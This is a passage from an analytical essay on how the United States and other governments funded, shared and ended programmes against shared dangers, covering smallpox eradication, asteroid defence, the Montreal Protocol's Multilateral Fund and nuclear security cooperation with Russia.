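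WHO's own rules made the shortage worse. Its regional offices controlled most of the smallpox budget, and money seldom moved between regions. For 1971, the office for the Americas had $569,000 for smallpox, though Henderson thought it could usefully spend at most $300,000 because the disease had almost disappeared there. The regional director wanted malaria funds in exchange for any smallpox money he gave up, and Candau did not change the allocation. In January 1975, Henderson learned from a published budget that WHO had cut its smallpox allocations by 29 per cent while appealing to governments for special donations.

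The savings from eradication went to American patients, employers and health services, while much of the money for it came from the foreign aid budget, so the obstacle that slowed the asteroid search also existed inside governments. The aid agency did not normally support large health programmes apart from malaria and family planning, and it would recover none of its spending when vaccination ended. But David Sencer's job as director of the CDC was to protect Americans from disease, and he concluded that this allowed and even required him to send staff and money to Bangladesh. According to Manela, he did so with few questions asked.

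The places where smallpox lasted longest could also have the least reason to fight it. Ethiopia had a milder form that killed few people, and the country also faced a civil war and many other health problems. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett concludes from an earlier model that coordination alone will not always achieve eradication, even if the world as a whole would gain. If eliminating a mild disease costs a country like Ethiopia more than it gains, the country will need outside help even if every other country promises to do its part.

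In Ethiopia, much of that help came from the United States. It provided nearly $2 million to lease helicopters between 1974 and 1977, and its aid agency gave another $3 million in 1976 and 1977. The campaign's staff contained the last Ethiopian outbreak in August 1976. By then refugees had carried the virus into Somalia, and WHO had to appeal for money again.

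## What events persuaded governments to start paying?

In most of these cases, paying was worthwhile for the United States years before it paid. Asteroids were no more likely to hit the Earth in 1998, when Congress ordered the first search, than in 1978. Americans were paying for smallpox vaccination long before their government decided in 1965 to support eradication. Comparing costs and benefits can show that a state had a reason to pay, but not why it started when it did.

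Political scientists often attribute the timing of government action to "focusing events", which are sudden, visible events that move a known danger up the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his theory as three things developing side by side: attention to problems, work on possible solutions, and political circumstances such as elections and the public mood. When they come together, a "window" opens in which a proposal can pass. A disaster can open the window by drawing attention to a problem. But attention soon fades, so the event mostly helps people who already have a proposal.

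Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the definition to events that are sudden and fairly rare, that do harm or reveal a possible future harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which will matter. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to a new law on oil pollution. School shootings also attract great attention, but they seldom change American law. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that interest groups often try to widen or contain the debate after an event, so its effect depends partly on who is organised.

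The word "potential" makes the theory hard to refute, because an event that leads to no action can be classed as only a potential focusing event instead of counting against the theory. A fairer test is whether the money came soon after the event and paid for something people had already proposed.

### From the coup to the vote

The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 fits Birkland's definition well. Its leaders held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, under house arrest for three days, and the world could see that control of the Soviet arsenal might break down. Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, was in Moscow that month and came home convinced that the Soviet Union was finished.

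Soon after the coup, some American officials talked of a sweeping programme of technical aid, but by mid-November they had neither the authority nor the money for it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent committee in the House, had meanwhile secretly negotiated a plan with senior members of the Bush administration. It would have let the president spend up to $1 billion of the Pentagon's money on food and medicine for the Soviet Union and on moving its military into civilian work, including by retraining officers and weapons scientists. *Democrats Warn They May Drop Soviet Aid Package* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that the two men surprised their colleagues with the plan just as Congress was settling the final details of a defence bill.

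The aid plan came at a bad time. The United States was in a recession, and Democrats were accusing President Bush of neglecting Americans at home. Republicans said the aid plan did the same. Harris Wofford, a Democrat, had just won an upset Senate election by stressing domestic needs. Bush's administration would say only that it had "no objection" to the plan, and Nunn withdrew it on 13 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*.

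Twelve days later the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let Bush spend up to $500 million to help dismantle Soviet weapons. The same day it approved another $200 million, by 87 to 7, for an airlift of food and medicine. The Los Angeles Times article *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* called these votes "startling reversals". The coup can't explain the change, because it had happened about three months before both dates.

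On 21 November, Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar invited a group of senators to breakfast. Ash Carter, a physicist who had turned to security policy, presented a report he had co-written on where the Soviet nuclear weapons were and what could happen to them. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the meeting as apparently pivotal. The essay also traces the idea to 1982, when the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, began bringing American and Soviet experts together to discuss how to avoid nuclear war. By 1991 Nunn and Lugar were on a small Carnegie committee that met regularly to discuss how to stop the spread of weapons.

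Some senators had told Nunn that they couldn't explain the first plan to voters in a one-minute sound bite. The briefing gave them a simpler explanation, that particular weapons in particular places might fall into the wrong hands.

But the essay depends heavily on the recollections of people who did the preparation, and other things also changed in those twelve days. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), senators gave several reasons for their votes. A delegation of Soviet scientists, led by a deputy minister, had come to Washington to ask for help. Intelligence agencies had warned of instability. The sponsors had dropped the retraining and added conditions. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, had said his party would vote against the defence bill if it contained the first plan, but he co-sponsored the second. He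 and the Democrat Al Gore also agreed that nobody should attack Bush for spending the money.

The weapons measure's narrower content was probably not decisive, since the food aid passed by a slightly larger margin in a separate vote. The sponsors presented both measures as protection for Americans. Robert Byrd, who had voted against most foreign aid for years, wanted his constituents in West Virginia to know that the weapons money was not aid in the usual sense.

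Congress was discussing Soviet weapons in late 1991 because of the coup. A usable plan existed because of the years of research, and the briefings help explain why senators who had rejected a similar idea accepted this one. Nobody can say how many of the 86 votes were due to Carter and how many to the Soviet visitors or the truce between the parties. But without a prepared plan, the opportunity might have passed, because Congress was about to adjourn and Nunn feared that election-year politics would kill the proposal in 1992.

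### Comets, explosions and NASA's budget

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter while astronomers watched. In February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with flying glass. Both events seem likely to have made governments more willing to pay.

Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, an American group that campaigns for space exploration, compared such events with what Congress and NASA did next. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew by More Than 4000%* (Dreier 2023) finds that American asteroid policy did respond to them. The table shows those responses alongside the funding.

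| Event | Political response | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1989: the asteroid Asclepius passes close to the Earth | Congress orders a study in 1990 | No request for funding |
| 1994: Shoemaker-Levy 9 hits Jupiter | Congress asks for a search for asteroids over 1 km wide | Still only $4 million a year in 2009 |
| 2004: the asteroid Apophis passes close to the Earth | Congress orders a search for smaller asteroids in 2005 | None specified in the law |
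| 2013: an asteroid explodes over Chelyabinsk | Congress holds hearings | $40 million in 2014 and $60 million in 2018 |

The comet therefore led to an instruction within a few years but brought hardly any money in fifteen years. The budget for 2014 was ten times that for 2009, but the explosion probably wasn't responsible for the whole increase, which seems to have begun earlier. According to Dreier's 2019 article, the search "limped along" for five years after the 2005 law, which suggests that its situation improved around 2010. That year, President Obama told NASA to send astronauts to an asteroid, which gave the agency its own reason to find more asteroids.

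The biggest increase came much later. Hess reports in *Trump Urges Congress for Money to Defend Earth Against Disastrous Asteroids* that the administration asked for $150 million for fiscal year 2019, up from $60 million. Bailey Cunningham of the National Space Society, another campaigning group, notes that NASA's planetary defence budget for 2018 and 2019 equalled the previous ten years' combined. Much of the new money was for the DART deflection test. This increase came five years after the Chelyabinsk explosion, so it is hard to attribute to a brief period of public alarm. The Chelyabinsk asteroid was also far smaller than the 140-metre objects that Congress had told NASA to find, so completing that search would not have given the city any warning.

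The Planetary Society summarizes the pattern in its slides on the subject as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". Congress can respond to a frightening event by ordering an agency to act, which costs nothing that year. The order then has to compete for money with everything else the agency wants to do.

### Nuclear security after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 should have been an ideal focusing event for nuclear security. They killed almost 3,000 people and showed that terrorists were willing to kill on a very large scale. The United States also had a proposal ready, from the task force that in January 2001 had called the theft of Russian weapons or material the most urgent unmet threat to the country. The task force had recommended spending up to $30 billion on the problem over eight to ten years.

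The Pentagon's part of the work barely grew. Congress authorised an average of $400 million a year for Cooperative Threat Reduction in the six fiscal years to 2001, and about $436 million a year in the next eleven. This 9 per cent rise was less than inflation.

These averages could hide a short-lived increase, and other departments besides the Pentagon were involved. Congress gave the Energy Department extra emergency money for nuclear security within months of the attacks. The G8 Global Partnership and the Energy Department's single programme for research reactors followed within three years. So the attacks probably raised spending on nuclear security. But the three American departments together spent little more than $13 billion over two decades, less than half of what the task force had wanted for a single decade.

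Much of the response addressed the danger people had just seen. The attackers had hijacked airliners, and DeLeo and colleagues describe major changes in aviation security around the world. The attacks even delayed the removal of uranium from Vinča, because the State Department office in charge of it was busy with Afghanistan.

### Did the ozone hole produce the Montreal Protocol?

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was falling each spring to about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals suspected of destroying ozone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes a study by James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner, who wrote that the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics of the international negotiations as well as the science".

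Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, however, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the treaty was preventive action and denied that it was a response to harmful events. He said that during the talks most scientists treated the ozone hole as an anomaly that didn't fit their models and might have had a natural cause. Those models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing levels of emissions.

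The dates mostly support him. The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978 and began to support international controls in 1983, two years before the British report. In 1987 the Reagan administration was divided over the treaty, and Sunstein describes how a cost-benefit study of skin cancer deaths helped to settle the argument. The strongest evidence linking CFCs to the hole came after the treaty was signed. An expedition to Antarctica announced its first results about two weeks later, and a full scientific assessment followed in March 1988. Sunstein lists that assessment among the things that led to the negotiations, although governments had signed the treaty six months earlier.

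Still, Benedick was describing what the negotiators relied on, and the hole might have alarmed voters and companies even though scientists couldn't explain it. In 1986, after the hole was discovered, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of an international freeze. Sunstein thinks its reasons remain unclear, since it was also making progress with substitutes that it could sell. Benedick also had a reason to play down the hole, because he was using the treaty to argue that governments should act on dangers such as climate change before the proof is complete.

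So the ozone hole did not prompt American policy, though it may have made the treaty easier to reach. Its effect is clearer after 1987. Once scientists had shown that CFCs caused the hole and that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, governments brought the deadlines forward and extended the treaty from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

### Dangers that give no warning

Smallpox eradication began without a focusing event. The disease killed people steadily, and neither the Soviet proposal of 1958 nor the American decision of 1965 followed a particular disaster. DeLeo and colleagues note that health problems usually reach the agenda through statistics that build up over time. The smallpox statistics had been bad for decades, and diplomacy determined when governments acted. In Kingdon's theory, a change in politics can also open a policy window, so a state can start paying without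 a shock.

Studying only the programmes that exist makes it easy to exaggerate the effect of shocks. Suppose governments start a programme after four of twenty alarming events. Someone who studies only those four programmes will find an alarming event before every one, even though only one event in five led to a programme. To know whether events matter at all, a researcher would also have to count the programmes that began in years without an alarming event.

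Events that led to little action are harder to remember. The near miss of 1989 led to a study. According to the bookseller Woodslane's description of a book by Birkland, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill because its effects were less tangible and the debate was already polarised. DeLeo and colleagues found in 2021 that Covid-19 had taken over the agenda of Congress and the press, but that governments had not yet learned much from it that they could apply to similar dangers.

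An event can serve as a warning without causing a disaster at home. The comet hit Jupiter, the ozone hole opened over Antarctica, which has no permanent population, and the Soviet coup collapsed in three days. People could connect each event with something worse that might happen to them. Warnings are easier to get for asteroids, because small ones hit the Earth much more often than large ones and give some idea of what a large one would do.

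Other dangers have no smaller version that comes first, or have one that is hard to see. A thief who takes uranium from a storeroom may leave no sign until somebody has built a bomb. Benedick points out that chlorine over Antarctica tripled without any visible effect on ozone, and then passed a threshold beyond which the ozone collapsed. Even then, American and Japanese satellites did not reveal the collapse, because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted. If the first visible sign of a danger is the catastrophe itself, any chance to persuade governments to pay comes too late to prevent it.

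The case for protecting against such a danger has to rest on argument, as much of the American case for the Montreal Protocol did. Argument can work, but in that case it took a decade of research and negotiation, and it helped that the chemicals had cheap substitutes. Governments let the smallpox campaign run short of money even though it was also cheap.

The next warning about asteroids will come in April 2029, when Apophis passes within 20,000 miles of the Earth. Apophis is larger than the Empire State Building, and it will be close enough for people to see without a telescope. NASA had considered reusing an existing mission to study it. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the agency's 2026 budget request proposed ending that mission.

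## How did other countries come to share the cost?

Once the United States was paying to reduce a danger that threatened every country, it usually asked the others to contribute. Burden sharing, the division of a common cost among states, is hard to arrange at that stage because the other countries have already seen that they will be protected even if they don't pay.

Take the large state that gains 30 billion dollars from a programme costing 20 billion. If it threatened to pay nothing unless the fourteen small states contributed 6 billion between them, they would not believe it, because they know it still gains 10 billion by paying alone. Now suppose the programme costs 32 billion. The large state would lose 2 billion by paying alone, so its threat is believable, and the small states, which together gain 70 billion, have good reason to contribute the missing 2 billion. A state therefore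 bargains from a stronger position when the protection costs slightly more than it is worth to that state. Actually stopping payment can also help, as when Congress halted money for the Russian nerve gas plant and then asked Russia to pay more itself.

A state that can't credibly threaten to stop paying can make contributing more attractive to others, for example by matching what they give. Suppose each dollar spent on guarding Russian uranium brings Germany 60 cents of benefit. Germany would lose 40 cents on every dollar it gave alone, but if the United States adds a dollar for each German one, Germany gets $1.20 of benefit for each dollar it gives. This works only if the American dollar depends on the German one, because if the United States would spend it anyway, Germany's dollar still brings Germany only 60 cents.

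Countries can also agree that each will pay a fixed percentage of the total, or they can divide the work into separate tasks. A country with its own task can see what its money bought, and everyone can see what is missing if it doesn't pay.

### Ten plus ten over ten

In June 2002, nine months after the September 11 attacks, the G8 governments met at Kananaskis in Canada and launched a Global Partnership against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The United States would provide up to $10 billion over ten years, and the other members (Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia) would together provide the same amount. The plan was nicknamed "10 plus 10 over 10".

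In their statement, in Hansard's *Global Partners Agreement*, the leaders gave priority to destroying chemical weapons, dismantling retired nuclear submarines, disposing of bomb material and finding work for former weapons scientists, with projects starting in Russia. They promised to "raise up to" $20 billion, so governments could fall well short of that sum without breaking their word.

Although the two halves were equal, the American half was mostly a promise to continue existing spending rather than to match what others gave. The Congressional Research Service puts the American pledge at up to $10 billion over ten years, and the three American departments were already spending about a billion dollars a year before Kananaskis. Washington had also argued for a decade that the work protected Americans, so few governments could have expected it to stop because one of them paid late.

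Other governments were slow to turn their promises into projects. Britain pledged up to $750 million, an average of $75 million a year. According to Hansard (2003), the minister Mike O'Brien told Parliament that Britain had spent about £15 million (roughly $23 million) in 2002–03 and expected to spend £33 million the next year. Work on submarines and spent fuel could begin only after Britain and Russia had made progress on the legal terms, a problem the Americans had faced ten years earlier.

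Parliaments added to the delay. In its report for the 2004 summit, the G8 said that some parliaments would not approve larger pledges until existing projects had made progress and spent their money. Some governments also wanted Russia to pay more. Three years later the G8 still described "continuing progress in turning initial pledges into projects". The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, found that many members had not fulfilled their pledges and that most of the ten-year goals were less than half met.

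The University of Toronto's *Global Partnership against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction* graded governments on the promise they renewed in 2007. Germany, Russia and the United States received the top grade and Japan the bottom one, with the others in between. Another University of Toronto assessment gave France and Italy the bottom grade. The grades don't show how much of its pledge each government had paid. The evidence on payments is best for the United States and Britain. For Germany, DefenceTalk, a military news site, gives only the pledge.

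| Payer | Promised over ten years | Evidence of payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | up to $10 billion | about $1 billion a year |
| Germany | up to $1.5 billion | top grade in both assessments |
| Britain | up to $750 million | £15 million in 2002–03; £33 million expected in 2003–04 |
| Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland, which joined in 2003 | no joint pledge | about $200 million committed to projects by 2004 |

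Even the United States may have fallen short. Congress provided roughly $13 billion for work in the former Soviet Union over two decades, but at most about $9 billion of that came after 2001. American projects in other regions may have made up the difference.

By 2012 the Partnership had 24 members and had allocated about $21 billion worldwide, which nominally met the target. But governments don't always spend what they allocate, and the total included projects outside the former Soviet Union. We also can't tell from the total whether the other countries provided their half.

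Partners could choose work that suited them. Britain took on submarines and their spent fuel, and put £70 million towards disposing of Russian plutonium. Germany concentrated on disposing of nuclear and chemical weapons. Canada reported work on chemical weapons, submarines, nuclear security and jobs for scientists. This choice could also bring in countries with a local interest. Retired submarines in the harbours of Russia's Northern Fleet, for instance, were a more immediate danger to Norway than to the United States.

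American officials lobbied in 2007 for a second round of "10 plus 10" after 2012, but the summit focused on other issues, according to World Politics Review's *Future Global Nonproliferation Partnership Would Need More Follow-Through*. In 2011 the leaders agreed to extend the Partnership.

### A fixed scale for the ozone layer

Protecting the ozone layer required poorer countries to change what their factories made and used. Those changes might be cheaper than further cuts in rich countries, but poor countries would be worse off if they had to pay for them themselves. In *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues discuss a model of this problem and conclude that it is difficult to find a solution that is both efficient and fair without transfers from rich countries to poor ones.

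The members of the Montreal Protocol agreed on such a transfer in 1990, when they set up the Multilateral Fund. Developing countries qualify for help if their annual use and production of CFCs and halons (fire-fighting chemicals) were below 0.3 kilograms per person at some point before 1999, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

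The Fund pays the "incremental" cost of complying, meaning the cost beyond what a country would have spent without the treaty. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of equipment to switch to a new coolant, but would have spent $1 million replacing old machines anyway, the incremental cost is $2 million. The Fund can also cover patents, training and the early scrapping of machinery.

The other members pay according to the United Nations' scale for dividing its own budget, adjusted so that no country pays more than 22 per cent. This cap shifts some of the cost from the largest payer to the rest. In a simplified case where the United States has a UN share of 22 per cent and the other contributors together have 48 per cent, the United States pays 22 per cent of the Fund and the others divide the remaining 78. A country with a UN share of 6 per cent then pays 9.75 per cent.

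A fixed scale of contributions makes a larger programme worthwhile for each payer. If a state receives a share s of the total benefit B, paying the whole cost C is worthwhile only if sB > C, but paying 22 per cent of it is worthwhile if sB > 0.22C. Suppose an extra $100 million would bring the world $300 million in benefits, and one country would receive a tenth of them. It would not spend $100 million to gain $30 million, but it would spend $22 million. The scale therefore has some of the effect of matching contributions, as long as the others pay their shares.

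The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The Fund's first three-year budget, for 1991–1993, was $160 million according to the Fund and $240 million according to TEAP. The budget for 2024–2026 was $965 million, including $429 million left over from earlier years and $525.6 million in new contributions. The United States would owe at most about $116 million of the new contributions, or $39 million a year.

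The scale fixes each country's share, but governments still have to agree on the total. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) covers the most recent argument. TEAP estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. The United States and Australia replied that the previous round had far exceeded the need, and the United States called TEAP's scenarios "maximalist". China, Indonesia and others wanted the Fund to meet the needs TEAP had identified.

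TEAP later lowered its estimate to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November the members agreed on $695 million, with $360 million in new money and $335 million left over. This total is about 57 per cent of TEAP's low estimate, and new contributions are almost a third lower than in the previous round.

The large unspent balance supports the American complaint that the Fund had received more than poorer countries could use in three years. But those countries may need more in the next three, when they have to nearly finish phasing out one group of chemicals, HCFCs, and begin cutting another, HFCs, which warm the climate.

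The payers influence the total partly because of how the treaty's members make decisions. As of July 2026, the members had never held a vote, so a large contributor could hold out for a smaller budget. In 1966, by contrast, poorer countries outvoted both superpowers on the WHO budget for smallpox.

The treaty is also stricter about chemicals than about money. In 2025 its members suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with them, the first such penalty in the treaty's history. But in 2023 some delegations questioned whether contributions to the Fund were binding, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *MOP35 parties adopt 1bn Multilateral Fund replenishment to implement Montreal Protocol* (2023). The division between payers and recipients is also outdated. China still counts as a developing country, under a test based on how much of these chemicals a country used in the last century.

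### Europe inspects the American crater

Two international groups, which the United Nations endorsed in 2013, coordinate defence against asteroids, but each member pays for its own work and there is no common fund. NASA coordinates the International Asteroid Warning Network, which connects observatories with the centres that calculate orbits. In the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, space agencies work out how they might deflect an asteroid and what each could contribute. Neither group can make a member build a telescope or launch a spacecraft.

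Europe's largest contribution so far has been to examine the result of DART, the American deflection test. ESA's *Hera takes flight* (2024) describes the Hera spacecraft's launch from Florida on an American rocket in October 2024. Hera reached the asteroid Dimorphos in November 2026. *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that DART left a stadium-sized crater spanning the asteroid's whole width. The impact also flattened one side and left Dimorphos tumbling chaotically. Hera found hundreds of boulders, each several metres across, orbiting Dimorphos and its companion asteroid.

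Telescopes had already measured how much DART's impact changed Dimorphos's orbit, but engineers also need Dimorphos's mass to predict what a similar collision would do to another asteroid. DART had a mass of about 570 kilograms and hit at about 6,250 metres per second, so it carried roughly 3.6 million kilogram-metres per second of momentum. Suppose the collision changed the asteroid's speed by 2.7 millimetres per second. If Dimorphos has a mass of 4 billion kilograms, its momentum changed by 10.8 million kilogram-metres per second, about three times what DART carried. If its mass is 5 billion kilograms, the change was nearly four times DART's momentum. The extra push comes from debris flying off the surface, like exhaust from a rocket. Engineers who overestimate this push could send a spacecraft that is too small.

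Hera cost Europe at least as much as DART cost the United States. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026), Germany provided about 130 million euros, or 37 per cent of the funding. The German company Jena-Optronik developed the main cameras, and Japan's space agency helped develop a heat-sensing one. Contributors could get work for their own engineers as well as a share in the Earth's protection, while a payment into a common fund would not necessarily have brought them that work.

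### Did partners add money or replace it?

| Arrangement | Who pays | How binding it is | What it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G8 Global Partnership | United States up to half, others the rest | political promises to "raise up to" a total | securing and destroying weapons and material |
| Multilateral Fund | richer members on an adjusted UN scale, none above 22 per cent | a treaty provides for it, but some governments dispute the duty to pay | poorer countries' extra costs |
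| Asteroid warning and planning groups | each member pays for its own work | voluntary | observations, warnings and mission plans |
| Hera | European governments, with Germany at 37 per cent, and Japan | voluntary | examining the result of DART |

A partner's contribution raises total spending on protection by its full amount only if nobody else spends less in response. If the partners give $500 million and the United States then spends $300 million less than it would have, the total rises by only $200 million.

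American budgets did not fall for long enough to suggest that partners' money replaced American money in Russia. In early 2001, before the Global Partnership existed, the Bush administration proposed cutting the Pentagon's programme by nearly 10 per cent and taking more than $100 million from the Energy Department's nonproliferation work. It increased funding for 2003, 2004 and 2006, but its budgets for 2005 and 2007 again cut the Pentagon's part by 10 per cent. The three departments together were still receiving about a billion dollars a year in 2012.

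Most of the partners' money therefore probably added to American spending rather than replacing it. Without partners, however, Congress might have raised spending from its steady level towards the $30 billion that the Energy Department's task force had recommended. Partners may also have counted money they would have spent anyway. Britain, for example, had been developing such programmes since the late 1990s, and nobody can say how much of its $750 million pledge was new.

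In the Multilateral Fund, one country's money can't easily replace another's, because a smaller total reduces everyone's contribution. The United States was also unlikely to pay the whole cost of converting factories in China and India, some of which would compete with its own. But the Fund may have displaced other aid to poor countries. Kaul and colleagues point out that money for global public goods often comes out of development aid, so paying for a new refrigerator production line in one country could leave less money for clinics in another.

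Hera provided measurements that DART could not make. Hera might still have saved the United States money if NASA would otherwise have sent a second spacecraft to inspect the crater.

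## Why do programmes paid for by one country shrink or end?

Spending on a shared danger can stop because the task is finished. Nobody has to guard the uranium that American planes took out of Kazakhstan in 1994, and countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination once the disease was gone. Spending can also stop because the recipient refuses more help, politics change in the country that pays, or the danger looks small.

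A danger may look small only because a programme is still containing it. Suppose guards and alarms cost $10 million a year and hold the yearly chance of a $10 billion theft at 0.1 per cent. Without them it would be 1 per cent, so cancelling them would add $90 million a year to the expected loss. But a legislator who sees only the remaining risk will put the expected loss at $10 million a year and wonder whether the guards are worth the money.

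The end of American nuclear security work in Russia involved all four causes.

### Moscow declines, in three steps

The 1992 agreement that gave Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) its legal basis in Russia was due to expire in June 2013, after extensions in 1999 and 2006. In 2012 the United States proposed another extension. Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain* reports that Senator Lugar described the American draft as virtually identical to the existing text, including the liability terms that Russia had disputed for years. On 10 October Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that the Americans knew Moscow did not want another extension.

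Russian officials gave several reasons for leaving the Nunn-Lugar agreement. They told the Americans that Russia no longer needed the money and stressed the need to guard state secrets, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Walks Out of Nunn-Lugar Agreement*. A diplomatic source told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that the agreement was "discriminatory" and ignored how much Russia had changed since the 1990s. The Foreign Ministry asked for "a more modern legal framework", which left room for a different deal. Later that month, the Russian government was still looking for money in its own budget to continue the disarmament projects, according to *Russia in Review* (2012), a digest from Harvard's Belfer Center. So Russia may have been able to replace the American money, but it had not yet done so.

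In June 2013, three days before the old agreement expired, the United States and Russia signed a narrower one. Horner and Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* reports that Russia would pay to destroy its own missiles and chemical weapons, and that its Ministry of Defence dropped out. The United States could still help secure nuclear material and convert research reactors. It also gave way on liability, agreeing that Russia could take a claim to court if the two sides did not settle it within 90 days.

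This division suggests that Russia cared more about secrecy than money. It ended the work that brought Americans closest to its armed forces and kept the work at civilian agencies, although it could have refused both. Paul Walker, a former congressional staff member, thought Russia had decided that "the meager funds weren't worth the foreign intrusion".

The narrower arrangement lasted eighteen months. After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the United States suspended cooperation on nuclear energy and science as part of its response. The House of Representatives passed a bill to bar new nuclear security contracts in Russia until the Energy Department had reassessed the work. Existing contracts were due to finish at the end of the year. At a meeting in Moscow that December, Russian officials told the Americans that joint work with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, was over, according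 to Arms Control Today's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015).

Rosatom blamed the United States for cutting off energy and science cooperation first. It said it would return to joint work "on the basis of equality, mutual benefit, and respect". Matthew Bunn, the nuclear security specialist, told PRI (2015) that with relations frozen over Ukraine, it was no longer politically viable for Russian leaders to present their country as weak and in need of American help.

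Congress voted the same month to withhold the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for nuclear security in Russia, but Moscow's refusal mattered more at first. *Hill Withholds Funds for Work in Russia* (Reif 2015) reports that about $100 million remained unspent from earlier budgets, enough to continue for a year if Russia agreed. The American restrictions became more important later. From fiscal year 2015 Congress largely prohibited the Energy Department from funding new work in Russia, and by 2020 no energy secretary had used the power to waive the ban. A separate law stops the Pentagon from spending CTR money there without specific authorisation. Even if Moscow agreed, the old programme could not restart without a change in Washington.

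For a while, the United States and Russia kept removing Soviet-supplied uranium from third countries, where Russia was a supplier and partner rather than a recipient. But in October 2016 Russia ended the agreement on converting its own reactors. Hecker (2016), an American nuclear scientist who had worked with Russian laboratories since the early 1990s, wrote that President Putin's conditions for resuming nuclear cooperation included a smaller NATO presence in the alliance's newer member states and compensation for sanctions. Improving the terms of a security programme could not have met those demands.

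### What the Americans left unfinished

Russia took over the missile work before the programme had met the Pentagon's targets for 2018. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculates that by May 2013 the programme had deactivated 82 per cent of the warheads it planned to, and had destroyed 72 per cent of the intercontinental missiles and 55 per cent of the mobile launchers it planned to.

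The unfinished work on nuclear material raised a more direct concern about theft. The Energy Department had expected to help Russia maintain its security systems until January 2018, but joint upgrades stopped at eight Rosatom sites. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), the most detailed public account of what remained, gives examples from the 25 sites where the Americans had worked. At one, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors. At another, Russia ended cooperation before signing contracts for a $1 million project to move the guards closer and a $300,000 update to the alarm software.

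These were small sums, and Russia could have paid them. An Energy Department spokesman said in 2015 that Russia would fund the work itself. Some of the people GAO interviewed believed, from conversations with Russian officials, that the sites generally had enough money, but others doubted that Russia had fully replaced the American funds. GAO could not settle the question because Americans no longer visited the sites and the Russian government refused GAO's requests for interviews.

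The outside experts GAO interviewed worried most about employees stealing material. They thought Russian managers would keep paying for guards and fences against outsiders but neglect the inventories and checks that catch dishonest insiders. One expert noted that the Russian security services had tightened their control of the closed nuclear cities, which may have reduced the danger for a time.

William Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, said in a Belfer Center statement that nuclear security was vastly better than in the early 1990s but that much of the work was at risk of deteriorating. Both claims are plausible. The Americans had dealt with the worst gaps first, so the projects still outstanding in 2014 probably mattered less than those of 1995. But the completed work could still deteriorate as equipment wore out.

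### Cuts that began before the break

The United States was already cutting its nuclear security budgets before Russia broke off cooperation. According to the Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group, the two main Energy Department programmes, which worked in Russia and many other countries, together received $862 million in fiscal year 2014. By the group's figures, the Obama administration requested $638 million for 2015 and Congress provided $597 million. About 85 per cent of the fall was in the administration's own request.

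According to a Belfer Center article from this period, some officials and politicians defended falling budgets as a sign that the job was going well. They had some grounds for this, since the number of countries with a kilogram or more of highly enriched uranium had halved, and a country that has given up its uranium needs no more removals. But the article notes that a year earlier the same administration had projected that it would need $100 million more. It also lists seizures of weapons-usable material from criminals in 2010 and 2011 and a serious security breach in 2012.

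Removing material from a site ends the cost of guarding it there, but installing an alarm at a Russian storeroom adds a cost that someone must pay every year. A government that cuts funding for both at the same rate ignores this difference.

### Requests, votes and closures in 2025 and 2026

An American president proposes a budget, but Congress decides how much to provide, and the amounts can differ widely. For example, Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed for NASA in 2026. The plan to end the mission to Apophis was a proposal that Congress had not passed.

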